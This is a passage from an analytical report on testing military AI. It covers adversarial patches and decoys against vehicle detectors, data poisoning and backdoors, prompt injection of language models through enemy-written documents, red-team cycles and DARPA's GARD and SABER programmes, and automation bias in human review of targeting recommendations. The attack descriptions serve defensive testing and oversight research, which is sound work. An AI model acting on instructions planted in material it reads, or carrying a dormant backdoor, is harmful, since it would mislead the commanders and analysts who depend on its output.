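| The network | Break-ins that copy, replace or disable the model | Ordinary cyber tests, extended to the AI component |

An opponent can change the scene without special access because its own vehicles are in it. Breaking into a network is harder but gives much more control. The National Academies consider cyber access the most likely source of risk to military AI. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) similarly finds that, for attackers with such access, cyber-attacks on the AI component are often more practical than mathematically crafted inputs.

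An enemy can also combine these routes. An army that retrains its software on recent battlefield footage is training on scenes that the enemy partly controls, so camouflage can also poison the data. The worst form of poisoning is a backdoor, a hidden fault that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears. Testers cannot try every possible trigger. The National Academies propose that testers make a model fail through a simulated backdoor and check whether its monitoring software detects the failure.

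Language models are vulnerable to hidden instructions because they receive their orders and the material they read as one stream of text. A model that summarises captured documents or social media posts may treat a sentence in one of them as a command from its user. An assistant would probably then produce a misleading summary, while an agent might act on the command. This matters for targeting because the enemy writes some of the material that such systems read. Testers can insert harmless, labelled instructions into a copy of the report feed and count how often the system follows them.

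### The red-team cycle

A red team, the group that plays the opponent, first writes down what that opponent wants, what it knows about the system and can reach, and how much time and money it has. The National Academies recommend research on two scenarios. In one, the opponent never gets past the cyber defences and relies on camouflage, concealment and denial. In the other, it tries to break in and then uses various attacks on the AI.

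Secrecy about the model may protect it less than its owners hope. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the research organisation RAND, trained a small network that labelled 73% of a standard set of photographs correctly. They then attacked it with five levels of knowledge:

| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
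|---|---|
| Everything, including the model's internal values | 8% |
| Training data and design | 10% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Design only | 15% |
| Neither | 18% |

The attacker with neither had to build a substitute model and design the attack on that, but the attack usually worked on the real model too. The fully informed attacker caused a loss of 65 percentage points, and hiding everything reduced that loss by only 10 points. However, the attacks altered the digital pictures directly, which an opponent outside the network could not do.

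Next the team measures the system without interference, and again with a harmless object of the same size in place of the attack. Researchers often leave out this second measurement, although it can change the conclusion. Shrestha and colleagues found that any object of the same size would have produced between half and nine tenths of their decals' apparent effect on vehicle detectors. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports that an optimised patch pasted onto images of car roofs cut a detector's accuracy score from 56% to 6%, while a random patch cut it to 20%. Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the optimised pattern, but by these figures the random patch alone accounts for 36 of the 50 percentage points.

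The team then attacks, the developers repair the system, and the team attacks again with full knowledge of the repair. This second attempt is an adaptive attack, meaning interference designed around the system's defences and changed as they change. Imagine the following results for a drone that looks for armoured vehicles:

| Round | Vehicles detected | Time to prepare the attack |
|---|---|---|
| No interference | 90% | |
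| Plain sheet of the same size | 85% | |
| First attack | 40% | 2 days |
| First attack, after the repair | 84% | |
| New attack, designed around the repair | 55% | 12 days |

A commander needs the 55% figure, though developers will be tempted to report the 84%. The repair still helped, because breaking the system now takes 12 days instead of two. The test report should include that time, since a defence that holds for 12 days may be good enough for a one-week operation.

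Published work often stops at the fourth row. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) reports a new attack, using light just outside the visible range, that existing defences could not stop. It also presents a detector built for that attack, which scored up to 99% on a measure combining precision and recall. Zhang and colleagues simulated small radar reflectors on top of military vehicles in radar images, which lowered a recognition model's score from 57% to 32%. Retraining the model brought the score back to 56%. They did not test larger reflectors, which they expected could obscure a scene completely.

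An opponent may also adapt during a single mission. *AdvDyn* (2026) describes an infrared patch whose heat emission can be adjusted, so its pattern can change when the background does. Trials with a fixed pattern would not test this kind of adaptation.

The National Academies find that improving a system's resistance to attack often lowers its performance, and that researchers do not yet understand this trade-off. Suppose a repair lowers detection from 95% to 90% on ordinary missions and raises it from 20% to 60% under attack. The repair improves average detection if the enemy attacks more than one mission in nine. But the enemy decides how often to attack and may save the attack for the mission that matters most, so this average can mislead just as the 99% score did.

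The team should also record how long the system's users take to notice that something is wrong. Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks and that a software update can go out within hours. Detection time varies widely and depends on luck, spot checks and statistical alerts. If users need three weeks to notice an attack and developers need two days to fix it, faster developers would make little difference. Zhang and colleagues compare this to the Second World War, when both sides kept defeating each other's radio and radar equipment, and success depended on how fast each side noticed the defeat, withdrew the equipment and sent out a replacement.

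Finally, the team tests the fallback while the interference continues, since jamming can also cut off the operator who is supposed to take over. A spare model is another possible fallback, and the National Academies suggest that the Air Force consider keeping some models in reserve for battle. But when the RAND researchers divided their data among three models so that two could stay in reserve, each model was weaker, and accuracy under the least informed attack fell from 18% to between 10% and 12%. A reserve probably makes sense only for an army with data to spare or good reason to think that the enemy has stolen its current model.

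### From the laboratory to the field

Most demonstrations alter image files or use small physical models. The "real-world" tests in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used toy cars at 1:24 scale. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports that its camouflage worked every time in a physical test, but the vehicles were 18-centimetre printed models in projected scenes. Such tests show that a pattern can survive printing and photography, but they provide little evidence of how it would perform on a dusty truck seen from a moving aircraft.

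Three studies of vehicles seen from above allow a more useful comparison:

| Study | Physical set-up | Digital or simulated result | Physical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | A Jeep filmed by a drone at up to 120 metres | Detection fell almost to zero | Patches stopped working above about 30 metres |
| Woo and Lee | Three cars filmed from about 40 and 60 metres | Accuracy score fell from 56% to 6% | Roof patches cut the detector's confidence to 20–75% of normal |
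| Shrestha and colleagues | Two die-cast models, photographed to imitate heights of 21–49 metres | 12% of attacks succeeded | None of 21 attacks succeeded |

The Jeep trial was the most realistic. A professional drone photographer filmed the vehicle with and without printed patches as it drove past buildings, through dense foliage and across high desert. The researchers gave the attacker every advantage, including complete knowledge of the three detectors. The patches still failed at higher altitudes, because the camera could no longer resolve their patterns. For surveillance from much greater distances, Zhang and colleagues estimate that each patch would have to be at least as large as a football field.

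In the Korean study, the patches lowered the detector's confidence even though the cars were more than 30 metres away, so height alone is not the limit. The effect probably depends on how much of the pattern's detail reaches the camera, which varies with the lens, the resolution and the size of the patch. Sharper cameras will show vehicles more clearly, but they may also pick up more of a hostile pattern. A detector can lose confidence and still detect a vehicle, and Woo and Lee do not report how many vehicles the detector missed outdoors. Their table of outdoor results cites a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, so the measurements may be older than the paper.

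Digital tests can also be a poor guide to which attack will work best outdoors. When the researchers inserted patches into images, strips around a car lowered the detector's confidence by up to 86%, compared with 73% for a patch on the roof. Outdoors, the roof patch generally worked better, probably because it moves with the car and stays in view. A red team that chose its attack from the digital results and tested only that one outdoors would have underestimated the danger.

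By the same arithmetic as for any run without failures, the result of zero in 21 rules out only success rates above 13.3%, so it is consistent with the simulated rate of 12.1%. Shrestha and colleagues estimate that they would need about 100 pairs of photographs to distinguish their result from the simulated rate, and they warn against applying the 13.3% limit to full-size vehicles outdoors. As in the Jeep trial, attacks in their simulation succeeded less often at greater distances. Against one network, with the camera nearly overhead, 69% of attacks succeeded at 19–30 metres and 4% at 50–63 metres.

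They also found a likely reason why field attacks are hard. A pattern made for one image hid the vehicle every time and disrupted recognition far beyond the decal's edges, but a single pattern that had to work on every vehicle, height and position mostly affected the area it covered. In war, the defender has an advantage because an opponent normally has to prepare a pattern without knowing where the camera will be. That advantage shrinks if the defender's drones always approach at the same height and angle.

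Video and additional sensors should help too. Zhang and colleagues calculate that even if an attack works on 99% of frames, the software would still identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, enough to track it. This assumes the attack's failures are spread evenly over time. But frames from one flight are not independent, so an attack could instead work for a minute and then fail for several frames in a row.

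A printed patch would not fool a radar, but a system with several sensors still has to combine their data correctly. The RAND study cites the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, which had cameras, radar and a laser scanner. In the 5.6 seconds before impact, its software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times, and each change erased the record of her earlier movement.

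### What DARPA has tried

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has run two programmes on these attacks. It created Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) to find defences that would work against broad categories of attack, because existing ones protected only against specific attacks defined in advance (DARPA, 2019). GARD's researchers released a testbed called Armory, a software toolbox, a dataset for studying physical patches, and sample defences for others to practise on, according to DARPA's page *GARD*. DARPA (2021) described Armory as a way to try defences against known attacks and then vary the scenario.

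DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reported that DARPA had passed some of GARD's tools to the Pentagon's AI office. The programme was due to wind down in fiscal 2024, and the next budget request included no money for it. Matt Turek, a DARPA official, said it had built "state-of-the-art defenses", but it appears not to have achieved its broader goal. The National Academies found in 2023 that defences prepared for known attacks do not work against new ones, and the near-infrared attack of 2025 again got past existing defences. GARD's more lasting contribution is probably its test equipment.

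Its successor, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), moves the tests outdoors and is meant to build a model red team that attacks complete military systems. DARPA's *SABER* page states that nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings and that the risks "remain largely unknown". Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, the programme manager, is particularly concerned about combinations of different attacks. He says in DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that researchers have not fully explored how an enemy could use them to cause real harm.

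*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) identifies eight points of attack, from the physical surroundings and the sensors to the stored data and the model. Under this plan, the red team first tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle, then tries to make an autonomous drone fail its missions. Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four experiments, so the team can learn from one and try again. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the team will receive different amounts of information about the systems, to show how much access matters, and must consider several sensors at once.

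SABER scores the red team's effectiveness, R, as follows:

R = 1 / (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, each converted to a common scale, and the three weights θ add up to one. If a vehicle averages 20 kilometres an hour normally and 2 under attack, P is 0.1.

Including time and cost is sensible because an attack that takes a year to prepare is a smaller threat than one that takes an afternoon. But a commander cannot always tell from a single score how badly an attack would affect the vehicle. With equal weights, an attack that nearly stops the vehicle (P = 0.1, T = C = 0.4) has an R of 3.3. So does a quick, cheap attack that slows it by only 30% (P = 0.7, T = C = 0.1). The report to a commander should therefore list P, T and C separately.

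No SABER results appear to be public yet. BAE Systems won a $3.9 million contract, according to Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract, with field tests to come. The FAQ mentions RACER, DARPA's self-driving off-road vehicle, as a system for the red team to attack. DARPA reports that a cavalry regiment already used RACER vehicles in a force-on-force exercise in November 2025.

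SABER also leaves out language models. Bastian said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that industry is red-teaming those, but not the older kinds of machine learning built into battlefield systems. This division of labour is reasonable for a self-driving vehicle, but it leaves a commercial language model inside a military targeting system only partly tested, because tests of the general product do not cover the military data, tools and users around it.

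### Are decoys the greater danger?

Many specialists think researchers exaggerate the threat from crafted attacks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to American forces than the academic literature implies, because they are hard to design and deploy and easier methods often work better. In one experiment, software identified speakers of Mandarin Chinese with 82% accuracy. A mathematically crafted distortion reduced that to 70%, ordinary static to 56% and a lower-quality recording to 32%. The National Academies likewise find that attacks requiring unimpeded access to a model are unlikely to be practical against fielded Air Force systems with normal protections.

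The objection is mostly right about printed patches seen from a distance, but the evidence for the wider claim is weaker. The crafted distortion in the speech experiment was designed to fool transcription software, not software that identifies speakers, so the comparison favoured the crude methods. The RAND study covered only attempts to hide things and left decoys for later work, so it cannot show how much damage decoys do.

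The assumption about access may also be wrong. The National Academies themselves note that an attack developed on an accessible model may work on a protected one, as it did in the RAND photograph experiment. The enemy may also obtain a model from a drone that comes down behind its lines. When the Pentagon adopts commercial language models, an opponent may be able to buy access to a similar version and practise attacks on it.

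The objection is a good reason to change the order of testing. A red team with a limited budget should start with decoys, nets, smoke and jamming, which any opponent can afford, then try crafted attacks where the system's design or exposure makes them plausible. It should adapt the simple methods as much as the crafted attacks, because an enemy that sees one type of decoy fail will build another.

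Decoys can also do harm by causing false alarms, even when they hide nothing. In the earlier example of a detector with clear sensors, 50 of 10,000 objects were threats and 19% of alerts were real. Suppose the enemy adds 200 decoys and the detector flags 80% of them. That adds 160 false alerts and lowers the share of real ones to 12%. If each takes two minutes to check, analysts need more than five extra hours. Zhang and colleagues observe that a flood of false alarms could wear down reviewers until they have to ignore the software. Scoring only the software would not reveal this effect. The National Academies find that the effect of such attacks on people and AI working together is not well understood.

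## How well people check AI advice under time pressure

A person checking an AI recommendation needs time and something to compare it with. Jamming and decoys can take away both. The available time is fairly easy to calculate, but how well people use it is less certain because the evidence consists of a few experiments, some well-documented air defence disasters and disputed reports from Gaza.

### How many seconds each drone gets

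For a threat detected at distance d and flying at speed v, with s seconds for processing, communication and the response, and n objects to judge at once, the time budget for human judgement is:

seconds per object = (d / v − s) / n

A drone flying at 40 metres a second arrives 100 seconds after the radar detects it at 4 kilometres. The table compares this with the case where jamming has halved the radar's range.

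| | Clear radar | Jammed radar |
|---|---|---|
| Detection range | 4 km | 2 km |
| Time until impact | 100 s | 50 s |
| Processing, communication and response | 40 s | 40 s |
| Left for human judgement | 60 s | 10 s |
| Per drone, with five drones and one operator | 12 s | 2 s |

Extra operators solve only part of the problem. If a proper check takes 15 seconds, one operator with a clear radar can check four of the five drones in time, and two operators can check them all. With the jammed radar, even five operators could not finish a single check, because they would have only 10 seconds.

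Faster software helps most when the radar is jammed. If engineers cut the other steps from 40 seconds to 30, the operator's available time grows by a sixth with a clear radar and doubles with a jammed one. Automation can give people more time to think, as long as commanders do not use the saved seconds to fire sooner.

The time an operator has to check each drone also depends on how far apart the drones arrive. If the same five drones arrive 30 seconds apart, the operator can spend 36 seconds on each with a clear radar and 10 seconds with a jammed one. An enemy that can control the timing will send them together to reduce that time.

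### When recommendations arrive faster than reviews

Planned targeting allows minutes or hours for each decision, but a high volume of recommendations can still leave reviewers short of time. Suppose software produces 25 recommendations an hour and each needs a 10-minute review. That is 250 minutes of work every hour, and a team of four reviewers has 240. By the end of a 12-hour shift, the team either has 12 recommendations waiting or has kept up by spending 9.6 minutes on each. If the software's output doubles to 50 an hour, the team either cuts its reviews to 4.8 minutes or falls behind by 26 recommendations every hour.

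Queues also form before a team reaches its limit, because recommendations arrive unevenly. This team can in theory review 24 an hour. In a standard queueing model with random arrivals and reviews of varying length, the average wait for a review is about 10 minutes at 20 recommendations an hour and about 55 minutes at 23. A commander whose target is about to move will not wait 55 minutes, so the pressure to shorten reviews starts while the workload is still below the team's limit.

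Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson said in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, though she added that AI was not necessarily the reason. According to GZERO Media (2026), Manson also reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. The Maven figures describe the software's capacity, and nobody has published how many recommendations people reviewed or how long the reviews took.

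Still, 1,000 ten-minute reviews a day would require only seven people on duty around the clock, and 5,000 would require 35. If a proper review takes two hours, because someone has to find recent images and consult a lawyer, the numbers rise to 84 and 417.

A large military can find enough people to check AI output, particularly if the software saves work elsewhere. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that 20 people in the XVIII Airborne Corps, using Maven, performed about as well as a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000 support staff. Some of the people freed by the software could check its output, so whether reviews get shorter is partly a staffing decision. Manson, a well-informed reporter, thinks the ability to cross-check is eroding in practice, though this is a judgement rather than a measurement.

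### What a review is worth

If 1,000 recommendations contain 50 errors, a reviewer who catches 80% of them leaves 10. One who catches 20% leaves 40.

The catch rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers can tell good recommendations from bad ones. A reviewer who rejected a random fifth of the recommendations would also catch 20% of the errors, but would throw out 190 good recommendations. Testers therefore have to plant known errors among sound recommendations and count both the errors reviewers accept and the sound recommendations they reject.

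A higher volume of recommendations does more damage if it also makes reviews worse. At the same 5% error rate, 5,000 recommendations contain 250 errors. If the rush lowers the catch rate from 80% to 20%, 200 of those errors get through, compared with 10 when there were 1,000 recommendations. Five times as many recommendations then lead to 20 times as many uncaught errors.

Better software can offset this. If it makes only 10 errors per 1,000 recommendations, even the weak reviewer leaves eight, fewer than the good reviewer left with the old software. But people may check less carefully when errors are rare, because a reviewer who has just approved 99 correct recommendations has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind with automation that was always highly accurate than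 with automation whose accuracy varied.

A second reviewer can help a great deal. If two people each catch 80% of the errors independently, two of the original 50 remain. But the second reviewer will catch almost no additional errors if both rely on the same outdated map.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its silence, without enough checking. It can lead to errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine raised no alert. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it deserves trust.

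*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment with a military task. Its 9,000 participants, about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, identified aircraft with advice supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little more relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those with the most. The difficulty of the task, general trust in AI and the adviser's described competence also affected the results. The evidence is probably thinnest for the best-informed people, since only 25 of the 9,000 correctly answered the questions testing knowledge of AI.

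In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or under and had attended university. Participants learned to tell their own side's aircraft from the enemy's by the taper of the wings, the wing tips and the tail. They practised five times with feedback and no time limit. They then completed ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds and could not see every feature clearly. After answering, they usually received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI system or a person, whether the adviser had finished its testing, and whether the advice was right.

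The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture:

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Trials in which people switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Estimated chance of following wrong advice when it came | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Trials counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

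The third row is more useful than the second because it covers only trials where the advice was wrong. In those trials, cadets followed the advice about one time in 12, and members of the public more than one time in six. The 95% confidence intervals, 4.4–12.1% for cadets and 15.0–21.3% for the public, do not overlap.

There is reason to doubt Kahn and colleagues' further conclusion that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, there should be about 524 trials. The paper reports 516, so its total appears to include trials in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. The advice was correct in roughly 258 of those trials, and the paper counts 229 of them, or 89%, as rejections. Cadets had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly during practice,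 so most of these "rejections" were probably by cadets who already had the right answer and had no reason to change it. The real rate of rejecting good advice could be much lower, but it cannot be calculated from the published figures.

The cadets' better result on wrong advice looks sounder, but they also differed from the public in ways that have little to do with AI. During practice, the public got 52% right on a question with two possible answers, barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap between cadets and the public remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex, but they could not adjust for motivation. Only 45% of invited cadets completed the survey, in return for a little course credit. The researchers do not claim to have proved that West Point's training made the difference.

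Three features of the West Point study's design make it hard to apply these percentages to a real command post. First, the advice was right half the time on a two-way question, which is no better than guessing, and no army would knowingly field such software. Real systems fail less often, and if Lyell and Coiera are right, people would then miss more of the failures. Second, every round with advice also had a time limit, so the results cannot be used to measure how much harm the time pressure itself did. Horowitz and Kahn treat that effect as already established by other research. Third, participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice, so the study could not measure errors of omission, such as approving a strike because the software gave no warning about a hospital.

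### Explanations, confidence displays and training

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when its testing was described as unfinished. For the public, the description made almost no difference (11.7% and 11.4%). Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' behaviour as well-judged trust. Trusting a tested adviser more would be sensible outside the laboratory, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Officers who rely this much on test results could make the same mistake with software that passed its tests under other conditions.

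These experiments did not give people a confidence level for each identification, so they did not test whether even a well-calibrated label such as "tank, 90%" helps.

The evidence on AI explanations is mixed and mostly comes from outside the military. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that the best designs make users question an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. CSET warns that language models can make users more willing to accept wrong recommendations. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) worry in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* that a chat interface encourages operators to think of the software as a human companion and to use it for tasks it hasn't been tested for.

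Explanations also take time to read. At four words a second, an operator with 12 seconds to respond to a drone could read 48 words and do nothing else. With two seconds, the operator could read eight. Planned targeting allows more time, but an explanation that the software wrote from the same faulty record as its advice is not independent evidence.

Training probably helps, although the West Point comparison cannot show which part of it does. Experience with a system can also make oversight worse. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that officers who repeatedly defer to recommendations may lose the ability to make difficult assessments themselves. In a 2022 study by Chong and colleagues, described by Horowitz and Kahn, people often blamed themselves for bad results and kept relying on an AI system that performed poorly, so teaching them to trust the software would not have helped.

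### Air defence crews that trusted too much and too little

The US Army's Patriot system fires missiles at aircraft and incoming missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. People were "in the loop" both times. According to CNAS (2026), automation was part of the reason the operators didn't understand what the system was doing. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. They write that the units normally defaulted to the automated settings.

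The British Ministry of Defence's 2004 inquiry into the Tornado found that the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly had probably failed. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

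A little more time might therefore have saved the Tornado's crew, but the Patriot crew could not know that. They believed a missile was heading for their radar, and if they had been right, waiting could have killed them. They had the formal authority not to fire, but they had no second source that contradicted the screen and had not been trained to look for one.

After the second loss, the US military effectively took Patriot offline, going from relying on the system too much to hardly using it. CNAS calls this loss of trust "even more catastrophic" than the shootdowns, which killed three people. That is a strong claim, but switching off missile defence during a war does carry a serious risk.

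In 1988 the crew of an American cruiser, the USS Vincennes, made the opposite mistake when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to the US Navy's investigation, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded a climbing aircraft with a civilian transponder code, but the crew misread the data in the few minutes they had, and some of them reported that the aircraft was descending towards them. This is a narrower account than that of Kahn and colleagues, who write that Aegis had correctly identified an airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

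### Review times in Gaza

The best-known claim about rushed reviews concerns Lavender, software that the Israeli military used in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine reported that Lavender had marked some 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) quotes the magazine's unnamed sources as saying that the role of people had been "pushed aside". Responsible Statecraft repeats the report that approvals took a few seconds. In the original article, one officer described spending 20 seconds on each target, and sources said the check was mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

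The Israeli military rejected this account in a published reply. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal requirements. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, also consider the reports that reviews took only seconds "likely incorrect". They think the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence commanders had decided to require. That would be a different failure with similar consequences, because a careful reviewer who applies a loose standard will still approve many of the wrong people.

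These accounts come from anonymous people who say they did the work and from the institution they accuse, which denies the claims, so none is an independent finding. They could also describe different units or different months of the war. Longer reviews were possible. A team of 25 people working ten-hour days could review 37,000 names in less than a day at 20 seconds each (206 hours of work), or in 25 days at ten minutes each (about 6,170 hours). Logs of when each officer opened a file, what evidence the officer looked at and how many names the team rejected would settle most of the dispute, but the Israeli military has not published any.

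### What witnesses told Congress about human approval

The US military maintains that commanders always make the final decision, according to GZERO Media. On 16 September 2026, witnesses told a congressional hearing that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control (Oliverio, 2026, Military Times). The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston.

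Their warning is expert testimony that Congress has not adopted as a finding, but it is plausible. An officer can sign off on a strike after ten minutes of checking or after two seconds. The signature records agreement either way, and the claim that commanders make the final decision can be true in both cases.

A deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, shows why people should investigate a suspected AI error before drawing lessons from it. According to *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026), nobody has publicly attributed the strike to AI, and commanders reportedly bypassed warnings that their intelligence was out of date. If so, the commanders had the information they needed to stop but failed to act on it.

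### People also make mistakes without AI

Supporters of military AI can fairly reply that tired, frightened people have always misidentified targets. The Vincennes crew did so even though they had accurate data. Automation bias alone does not prove that AI makes decisions worse, because the software's correct advice may help people more than its errors hurt them.

Let a be the share of cases in which the software is right, r the share of those cases that the team also gets right, and w the share that the team gets right when the software is wrong. Then:

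team accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × w

In a hypothetical case, operators are right 80% of the time on their own, and their software is right 90% of the time. With its help, they get 97% of cases right when the software is right, but only 40% when it is wrong. Their accuracy on the software's mistakes has halved, which is a clear case of automation bias, yet their overall accuracy is 91.3%, up from 80%.

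If jamming reduces the software's accuracy to 60% and the operators keep trusting it as before, the team's accuracy falls to 74.2%. If the operators' unaided accuracy stays at 80%, the software helps them only when it is right in more than about 70% of cases. In practice, jamming would make unaided operators worse too, so the threshold could be lower, and finding it requires testing the operators as well as the software.

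A trial comparing operators without AI, operators with it, and the software alone would settle the argument. Serving personnel would judge the same cases, with known answers, under the same time limits. The cases would contain a realistic share of threats, and some would include jamming, decoys or old records. Testers would have to report the total number of errors as well as the rates of misses and false alarms, because an army that uses AI to strike more often can cause more harm even if its error rate falls. An error rate of 2% across 5,000 strikes means 100 mistakes, compared with 50 for a rate of 5% across 1,000.

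The third group shows how much the operators contribute. In the example, the software would score 90% by itself in good conditions, so the operators add only 1.3 percentage points there, compared with 14.2 under jamming. A trial run only in good conditions could therefore make human review look like a waste of time.

Such a trial would need about 390 software errors per group to distinguish a group that gets 40% of those cases right from one that gets 50% right. This standard calculation treats the decisions as independent. If the software errs in 10% of cases, each group would have to make about 3,900 decisions. If it errs in 1%, each group would have to make about 39,000. One crew could not make that many in an exercise, so several units would have to work through the same set of cases over months. Planting extra errors would shorten the trial, but if the operators noticed how often the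 software failed, they would start checking it more carefully than they do in service.

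## Designing human control that works when seconds count

An operator whom jamming has left with two seconds per drone cannot decide carefully, even with better training or a clearer screen. Either the weapon holds fire, or people decide earlier, when they have time to think, and limit what the weapon may do afterwards. Most workable designs combine limits that a commander sets before launch with conditions under which the weapon must stop or return control to a person.

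### Limits set before launch

The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the United Nations' Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), calls for limits on the types of target, the duration and area of the operation, and the number of engagements. Under the draft, states should also ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters, for instance by learning during the mission, without human involvement.

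Limits on area and time reduce the number of harmless objects the software could misjudge. Suppose a drone searches for tanks over farmland with five civilian vehicles per square kilometre, and wrongly selects one civilian vehicle in 200. Over 40 square kilometres it passes 200 of them, so the expected number of wrong selections is one. Over four square kilometres, the expected number is 0.1. If another 60 civilian vehicles an hour drive into the smaller area, that number rises to 0.4 for an hour's search and 0.15 for a ten-minute search.

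A cap on engagements does not lower the error rate, but it limits the damage from a repeated error. If a bad update makes drones mistake tractors for tanks, a drone capped at one attack can destroy only one tractor. Fifty such drones could still destroy 50, so the cap has to cover the whole group. That requires the drones to report their attacks to one another, which jamming can prevent. Launching fewer drones is a cruder limit, but it does not depend on communication between them.

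The four limits depend on different equipment, some of which an enemy can interfere with more easily than the rest. A time limit needs a clock, and a cap for one drone needs a counter. An area limit needs navigation, so an enemy that spoofs satellite signals can lead a drone out of its area without triggering the limit. A limit on target type needs the recognition software, which is the part most likely to be wrong. A commander who doubts that software should tighten the other three limits rather than rely on an instruction to attack only tanks.

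Limits also go out of date as targets move. In the earlier example of a tank formation that scatters before a swarm arrives, a tank moving at 20 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in a circle of about 35 square kilometres after 10 minutes, or about 140 square kilometres after 20 minutes. The circle's area grows with the square of the delay, so halving the time between decision and attack cuts the search area by three quarters. A commander can set an area large enough to contain the tanks, but it will also include more farms and traffic.

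### Approval, veto and the default

Requiring a human to approve each action (a human in the loop) fails when time runs out, the link breaks, or the person approves everything. If the system instead acts unless a human vetoes it (a human on the loop), a distracted or slow operator or a broken link has the same effect as consent.

The weapon's default, to hold or to fire, determines what happens to every alert that nobody reaches in time. Suppose 200 of 1,000 alerts are real threats, close to the share in the earlier example with clear sensors. Suppose also that the crew judges correctly whenever it acts in time and otherwise does nothing.

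| Share of alerts on which the crew acts in time | Fires unless stopped | Holds unless approved |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 240 harmless objects attacked, no threats missed | No harmless objects attacked, 60 threats missed |
| 20% | 640 harmless objects attacked, no threats missed | No harmless objects attacked, 160 threats missed |

Which result is worse depends on the harm from each kind of mistake. Let p be the chance that an alert is real, M the harm from missing a threat and F the harm from attacking a harmless object. For the alerts that nobody reaches, firing does less expected harm than holding when:

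p > F / (F + M)

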